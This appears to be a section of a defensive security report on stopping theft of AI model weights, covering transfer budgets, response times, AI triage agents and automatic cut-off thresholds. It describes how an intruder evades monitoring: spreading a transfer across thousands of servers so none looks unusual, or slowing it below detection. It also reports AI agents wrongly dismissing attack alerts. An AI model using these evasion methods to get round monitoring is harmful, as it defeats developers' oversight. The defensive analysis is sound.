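| Outbound rate | Thief needs the whole file, uncompressed | Thief needs half the file, compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 200 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 TB a day | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 2.5 days |
| 2.7 GB a day | 2 years | 3 months |

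The last column is a cautious planning assumption. A thief may well need more than half of the file, and a model that the developer already stores at 4 bits per parameter may not work after being compressed another fourfold. But the developer doesn't control either value, and together they shorten the budget eightfold. The developer can limit the outbound rate, which can change the budget by a factor of thousands.

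The transfer rate has to be the total across every exit the intruder can use. If the intruder controls 10,000 model servers, each needs to send only 200 megabytes of the 2-terabyte file. At 10 megabits per second from each server, the whole file is out in 160 seconds, and no single server has sent enough to look unusual.

The delay *D* can use up the budget before anyone receives an alert. Software that totals traffic once a day may take 24 hours to detect a transfer, four times the 6-hour budget. The same software would be fast enough for a developer that limits outbound traffic to 100 gigabytes a day.

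### How long responses take

The best-known response target is CrowdStrike's "1-10-60 rule". CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) explains that the company devised the rule after it began measuring breakout time, which averaged just under two hours in 2017. An organisation that isolated an intruder within 60 minutes would usually do so before the intruder reached a second machine. Criminal groups now take 29 minutes on average, so an organisation can meet the rule and still act too late to keep the intruder to one machine.

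Detecting and stopping a theft of weights within 60 minutes is fast enough if the thief transfers a terabyte a day. At 1 gigabit per second, it is fast enough if the thief needs the whole file, but too slow if half the file, compressed fourfold, is enough. At 10 gigabits per second, it is too slow in both cases.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news article on CrowdStrike's 2019 survey of 1,900 senior IT professionals, reports that 95% couldn't meet the target. The average incident took 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain, including 31 hours for containment. These are respondents' estimates, and CrowdStrike sells products that promise to shorten these times. But 31 hours is about five times a 6-hour budget, so containment alone would exceed the budget even if the estimate were greatly exaggerated.

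In newer figures, automated responses are much faster than manual ones. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated security software, reports that its customers contained threats in four minutes on average in 2025 with AI and automation, compared with up to 16 hours by hand. For 2024, it gave a best time of three minutes with automation and 6.3 hours without it.

People are unlikely to have become less than half as fast in a year. Customers may have automated the easy cases first and left the harder ones to people, in which case the gap between four minutes and 16 hours partly reflects different kinds of incident. Containment also usually means isolating a laptop or disabling an account. Disconnecting a service that millions of customers use is a harder decision, and an automated system that can isolate a laptop in four minutes may not have permission to disconnect that service.

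Much of the human response time is waiting. *AI SOC Statistics* (Kohgadai, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 security leaders in which an alert waited an average of 56 minutes before anyone looked at it, longer than the entire 33-minute budget. The survey comes from a vendor of AI triage software, so it deserves some caution, but a busy team with thousands of false alarms could easily have a queue that long.

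Response also has to work at night and at weekends. In Sophos's cases, 79% of data thefts took place outside office hours, when a daytime-only team would be off duty. Those hours make up 70% of the week, so thieves favoured them only slightly. A transfer that begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday can run for 62 hours before staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday. At a terabyte a day, that is long enough to copy the whole 2-terabyte file.

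### What AI triage changes

AI systems can now do much of the work of deciding whether an alert is real. They save the most time by starting on an alert immediately instead of leaving it in a queue.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The assistant searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report. Over 108 alerts, the median time from loading an alert into the assistant to closing it was 11.5 minutes. The three analysts who used it most saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, but the estimate relies on their memory of how long the work took before they had the assistant, and they chose which alerts to give it.

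If the same work took 16 to 23 minutes by hand, the assistant saved 5 to 12 minutes. If alerts first waited 56 minutes in a queue, the total time would fall from 72–79 minutes to about 68. A developer would gain far more by letting the AI system start work as soon as an alert arrives, as long as it made few mistakes.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of system on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. Under each of five common designs, the AI agent dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The agents often searched the logs, found nothing, and took that as a sign that the alert was harmless. This is a serious weakness against state groups, which delete logs.

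Tsegai and colleagues then had one agent propose a decision, another challenge it and a third decide between the two. The system required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

The test was easier than those results suggest. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Simply passing on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, fewer than the AI system missed. An intruder scanning websites triggered nearly all the attack alerts, and none came from a transfer of stolen data. The results are good evidence that the way developers organise AI agents matters, but weak evidence that the agents would recognise a theft of weights.

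An assistant that can recognise a theft can't necessarily be trusted to stop it. Banstola and colleagues' assistant could read data but couldn't change anything. Analysts deleted its recommended action from 34 of the 108 reports, mostly because they rated the alert as less serious than the assistant had. In seven cases the assistant labelled an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless, though the assistant was clearly wrong in only one. If it had been able to disconnect machines by itself, it might have done so in many cases where a person decided to do nothing.

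### Automatic cut-off

To meet a budget of 200 seconds, the developer has to let software cut the connection without human approval. The software measures something simple, such as the amount of data leaving a server in a minute, and closes the connection when the measurement crosses a threshold. This reduces *R* to seconds, but every false alarm then interrupts the service instead of only wasting an analyst's time.

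How much a false alarm disrupts service depends on what the software disconnects. Suppose a developer checks each of 10,000 servers once a minute, and one check in a million gives a false alarm. That is about 14 false alarms a day. If each one takes a single server offline for 30 minutes, the developer loses 0.003% of its capacity, and customers probably won't notice. If each one disconnects the whole service for 30 minutes, customers lose access for about seven hours a day.

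So it makes sense to isolate single servers on weak evidence and the whole service only on strong evidence. But isolating single servers won't stop a thief who spreads the file across thousands of them, so the developer also needs a check on total traffic. That check takes one measurement a minute instead of 10,000, so at the same error rate per measurement it would shut the service down by mistake only about once in two years.

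An automatic shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the shutdown divided by the cost of the theft. If a 30-minute shutdown costs the developer $500,000 and a stolen model costs it $1 billion, that threshold is one in 2,000. In the earlier example of a network with rare thefts and frequent alarms, only one alarm in 1.8 million was real, so that detector would be useless for automatic shutdowns. To reach one in 2,000, it would have to cut its false alarms from 1,000 a day to about one. Even then, few customers would stay with a service that shut down every day, so the practical limit is stricter than this calculation.

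Caulfield's model has the same trade-off. At a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above average traffic, the defender stopped almost all theft, but the false alarms cost more than the data was worth. If traffic follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, harmless traffic on a link crosses that threshold in 6.7% of periods, compared with 0.13% at three standard deviations. The best defence set lower thresholds on the links with the steadiest traffic.

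An AI developer's model servers send out one kind of data in a known format, which should allow a low threshold. However, Brown and colleagues point out that the load on such servers varies a lot, so normal fluctuations could hide a thief's activity. The amount of data leaving a weight store that serves no customers should be much steadier, so automatic cut-off suits such a store better.

Software can also slow the connection instead of closing it. If an alarm automatically reduced the outbound rate from 10 gigabits per second to 100 megabits per second, the 200-second budget would grow to more than five and a half hours. A person could then check the alarm while customers still had service, though slower. This would work for a text service that can run at the lower rate for an hour, but would hardly work for one that sends video.

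### Where monitoring decides the outcome

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* divides thefts into three groups by speed: those too fast for people to intervene, those that take days or weeks, and those that take months or years. The boundaries depend as much on how quickly the developer can respond as on how quickly the thief can transfer the weights. A team that needs 16 hours to respond is too slow to stop a six-hour transfer, but a team that needs one hour has five hours to spare.

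If a theft is too fast for people to stop, an alert can't help unless software acts on it. Whether the theft succeeds then depends on how low the cap on outbound traffic is and whether the automatic cut-off works. Better analysts make no difference until the developer has slowed the transfer enough for people to respond.

Monitoring matters most when the transfer takes days or weeks, because people then have time to act and the model is still valuable when the thief finishes. At the detection rate for espionage, defenders would notice only 5.5% of ten-day transfers. To notice 95%, they would need about a 26% chance of detecting the transfer each day. That target is demanding for a whole corporate network, but perhaps reasonable for a few closely monitored exits from a weight store.

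Even at the espionage rate, a theft that lasts a year has an 87% chance of being detected, and the model may have lost most of its value before the copy is complete. The thief can lower the risk of detection by sending less each day, but the theft then takes even longer. The paper argues that any detection system forces the thief either to risk detection or to slow down to a level the system can't detect.

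### Catching the intruder before copying starts

A developer that is unlikely to detect the transfer itself can still catch the intruder earlier. The intruder in the first invented example spent 28 days in the network before sending anything. At the espionage rate, the developer has a 15% chance of detecting the intruder in those 28 days, about 26 times the chance during a one-day transfer. At the rate for all intrusions, the chance is 75% over the 28 days and 4.8% during a one-day transfer.

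The same formula also works in reverse, to show how short a developer's median dwell time would have to be. Let *W* be the time from first access to the detection deadline, which is the time before copying starts, plus the copying time, minus the response time. To have a 95% chance of an alert within *W*, the median dwell time can be at most

*W* × ln 2 / ln 20, or about 0.23 × *W*.

The table applies this to the invented intruder, to a human team that needs six days (about the pace of Mandiant's red teams), and to an AI agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra was on AISI's hardest simulated network.

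| Time before copying starts | Copying time | Response time | Time to the deadline | Longest acceptable median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 48 hours | 12 hours | 29.5 days | 6.8 days |
| 28 days | 6 hours | 12 hours | 27.8 days | 6.4 days |
| 6 days | 6 hours | 12 hours | 5.8 days | 32 hours |
| 5 hours 18 minutes | 6 hours | 12 hours | none | impossible |
| 5 hours 18 minutes | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
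| 5 hours 18 minutes | 200 seconds | 1 hour | 4.4 hours | 1 hour |

Mandiant's espionage median of 122 days is about 18 times the limit for even the slowest of these thefts, and the overall median of 14 days is about twice that limit. Sophos's monitored customers had a median of two days, which would be short enough for the 28-day intruder but not for the six-day one. However, those customers mostly faced criminals who made less effort to hide.

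A faster response helps very little against a slow intruder. Cutting response time from 12 hours to one would raise the acceptable dwell time in the second row only from 6.4 to 6.5 days, so the developer would do better to spend the money on detection. Against the AI agent, the same cut would give the developer some chance of stopping the theft, whereas a 12-hour response gives none.

The developer can reach 95% by combining stages. If it has a 50% chance of catching the intruder before copying starts and a 90% chance of stopping the transfer, the intruder gets past both only 5% of the time. This assumes the two chances are independent. They aren't if the intruder works from equipment that nobody monitors and can also send the weights out through it, because both defenses would then fail for the same reason.
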